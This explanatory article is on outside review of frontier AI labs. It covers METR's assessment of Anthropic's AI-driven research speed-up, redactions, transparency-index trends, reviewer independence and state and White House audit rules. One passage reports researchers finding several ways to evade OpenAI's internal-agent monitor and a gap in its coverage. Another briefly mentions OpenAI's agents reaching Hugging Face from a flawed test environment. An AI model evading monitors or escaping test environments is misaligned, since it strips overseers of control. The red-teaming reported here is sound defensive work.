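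Anthropic's denial in August that AI had doubled its research speed doesn't directly contradict METR's figure of a twofold overall acceleration, because METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, other causes added 0.2, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), or somewhat more if it was already helping in the earlier period. Anthropic's statement could have been accurate while the report as a whole still gave too mild an impression, and an outsider with only the public report could not have known that.

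Outsiders could not have properly measured the acceleration themselves either. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* As thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

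The finding mattered because Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

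### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

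Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If rivals did speed up, the risks METR worries about would grow.

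This reason is plausible, because a rival would like to know how Anthropic doubled its pace. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead and is about to sell shares. Readers can't judge whether a particular passage would have helped a rival without seeing it.

Readers can't infer much from the amount of redaction either. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the missing pages hide something embarrassing. A company with something to hide would certainly redact heavily, but a company worried only about rivals might do so 90 percent of the time. Heavy redaction should then raise the reader's estimate only slightly, to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22 percent.

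METR's access made crude deception less likely, but it didn't allow full verification, because the evidence came from Anthropic, whose staff collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret the evidence they had. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevented them from assessing it themselves.

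Confidential disclosure would answer most of Anthropic's objection. The full report already exists, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. A regulator who read it in confidence could give a second opinion without revealing anything to rivals, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

No law required Anthropic to give METR this access. Plaintiffs can use a company's candour against it, as California did when its lawsuit against OpenAI cited the company's own research and announcements. Courts can also use a published safety policy to help decide what counts as reasonable care, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted in 2025. A frank report can also help competitors, or reveal that a model has reached a threshold and needs further safeguards before release.

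How much a company gains from publishing a frank risk report depends on whether its rivals publish too. Suppose that publishing costs each of two developers $10 million in legal exposure and lost secrets. If only one publishes, it wins $6 million of business from customers who value openness, so it ends up $4 million worse off than if it had stayed silent. But if its rival has already published, staying silent costs it $15 million in lost business, so publishing is cheaper. The two developers might therefore both publish or both stay silent, since in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. They would both prefer that neither published, since that would cost them nothing.

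A joint agreement could lead companies to disclose more, because if every company had to do so at once, none would lose business by going first. On 4 September 2026, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the leading companies to negotiate an industry-wide safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

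Some companies already see benefits in openness. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share sale in history, and investors may trust a company more if outsiders have examined it. Thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but came to value them. A company with a published framework can also offer lawmakers a model for legislation, making them more likely to require what the company already does.

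Critics think this gives companies too much influence. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. AI Central also suspects that compliance costs favour large companies, and adds that developers who release their models' weights have no central organisation where an evaluator could be placed. The second claim is overstated, because companies such as Meta have also released weights. AI Central's better objection is that these proposals address company procedures but not the flawed test environment that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

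### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies have not become steadily more transparent. The unravelling argument predicts that they would have if customers and investors strongly rewarded openness. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the index in October 2023 with 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the wages it pays for data work. A developer gets a point for each indicator it satisfies.

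| Edition | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The average for 2025 comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which ranked IBM first and found developers most secretive about areas such as their training data and computing power. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

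Part of the 18-point drop comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on topics such as how developers acquire data and monitor their models, and made several existing ones stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. If those four had averaged 20, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and adding the four would explain roughly half of the drop.

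New entrants can't explain the declines at Meta and Mistral, though stricter indicators might explain some of them. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. That fits the two-developer example, in which customers do little to punish a developer's silence when its rival is silent too. The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company could score well with unchecked statements.

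### Who controls the reviewer

An outside reviewer is less independent if the company it reviews pays it, chooses it or can dismiss it. METR avoids the first problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its reviews. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR says AI companies still give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its own research as well as its reviews.

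Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and can decline to invite back one they dislike. A reviewer that depends on access may soften its criticism to keep that access, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's blunt verdict on the August report suggests that it didn't soften its criticism there, but a less established group might find it harder to be blunt. American listed companies must tell investors when they replace their financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with it. A similar rule for AI reviewers would make it harder for companies to drop a critic quietly.

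Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic has since set out three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*:

- At the first level, reviewers investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly.
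- At the third, they get access much like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

METR has the third level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has only the first level, so Anthropic could block its review.

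Deep access matters because reviewers' early impressions can be wrong. As METR received more detailed data, it changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic's progress. METR also wants companies to let reviewers interview staff privately, since an engineer may be less frank with a manager in the room.

Reviewers can learn still more if they test a company's systems themselves. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get round the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways to do it, and also found that the system had not covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The review led OpenAI to change its practice. The company explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6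 Astra.

Companies take a risk when they share secrets with outside reviewers, because a group that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the California and New York laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

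In September, California passed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires anyone to get an audit. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. MLex expects the laws to lay the groundwork for compulsory audits.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, have promised the federal government that they will undergo audits. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'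 Safety Accord*.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, annually from 2028 | No | Promised, with an auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the developer's safety framework | Compliance with state law | Whether internal controls work |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, with a state register to consult | The company |
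| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None | None |

Illinois law will require developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents they redacted for the public, though developers can impose security and confidentiality rules (Wilson Sonsini). Developers must then publish a redacted version of the audit report (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

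A developer with a vague framework could easily pass the Illinois audit, a weakness the audit shares with SB 53. An auditor who checked only compliance might also have approved Anthropic's August report if the company had followed its own procedures. METR found the understatement because it examined whether the report gave an accurate picture.

The accord's auditors could start much sooner, and their task, checking whether controls work, is closer to what OpenAI needed before July. But they report to a committee of the company's own board, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes no requirement to publish their findings. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

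On 3 December, the White House announced the deadline for hiring auditors and said each company would aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The control standards also have January dates, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but METR, even with exceptional access, needed eleven weeks to investigate one question at one company. In Illinois, compulsory audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in about three years.
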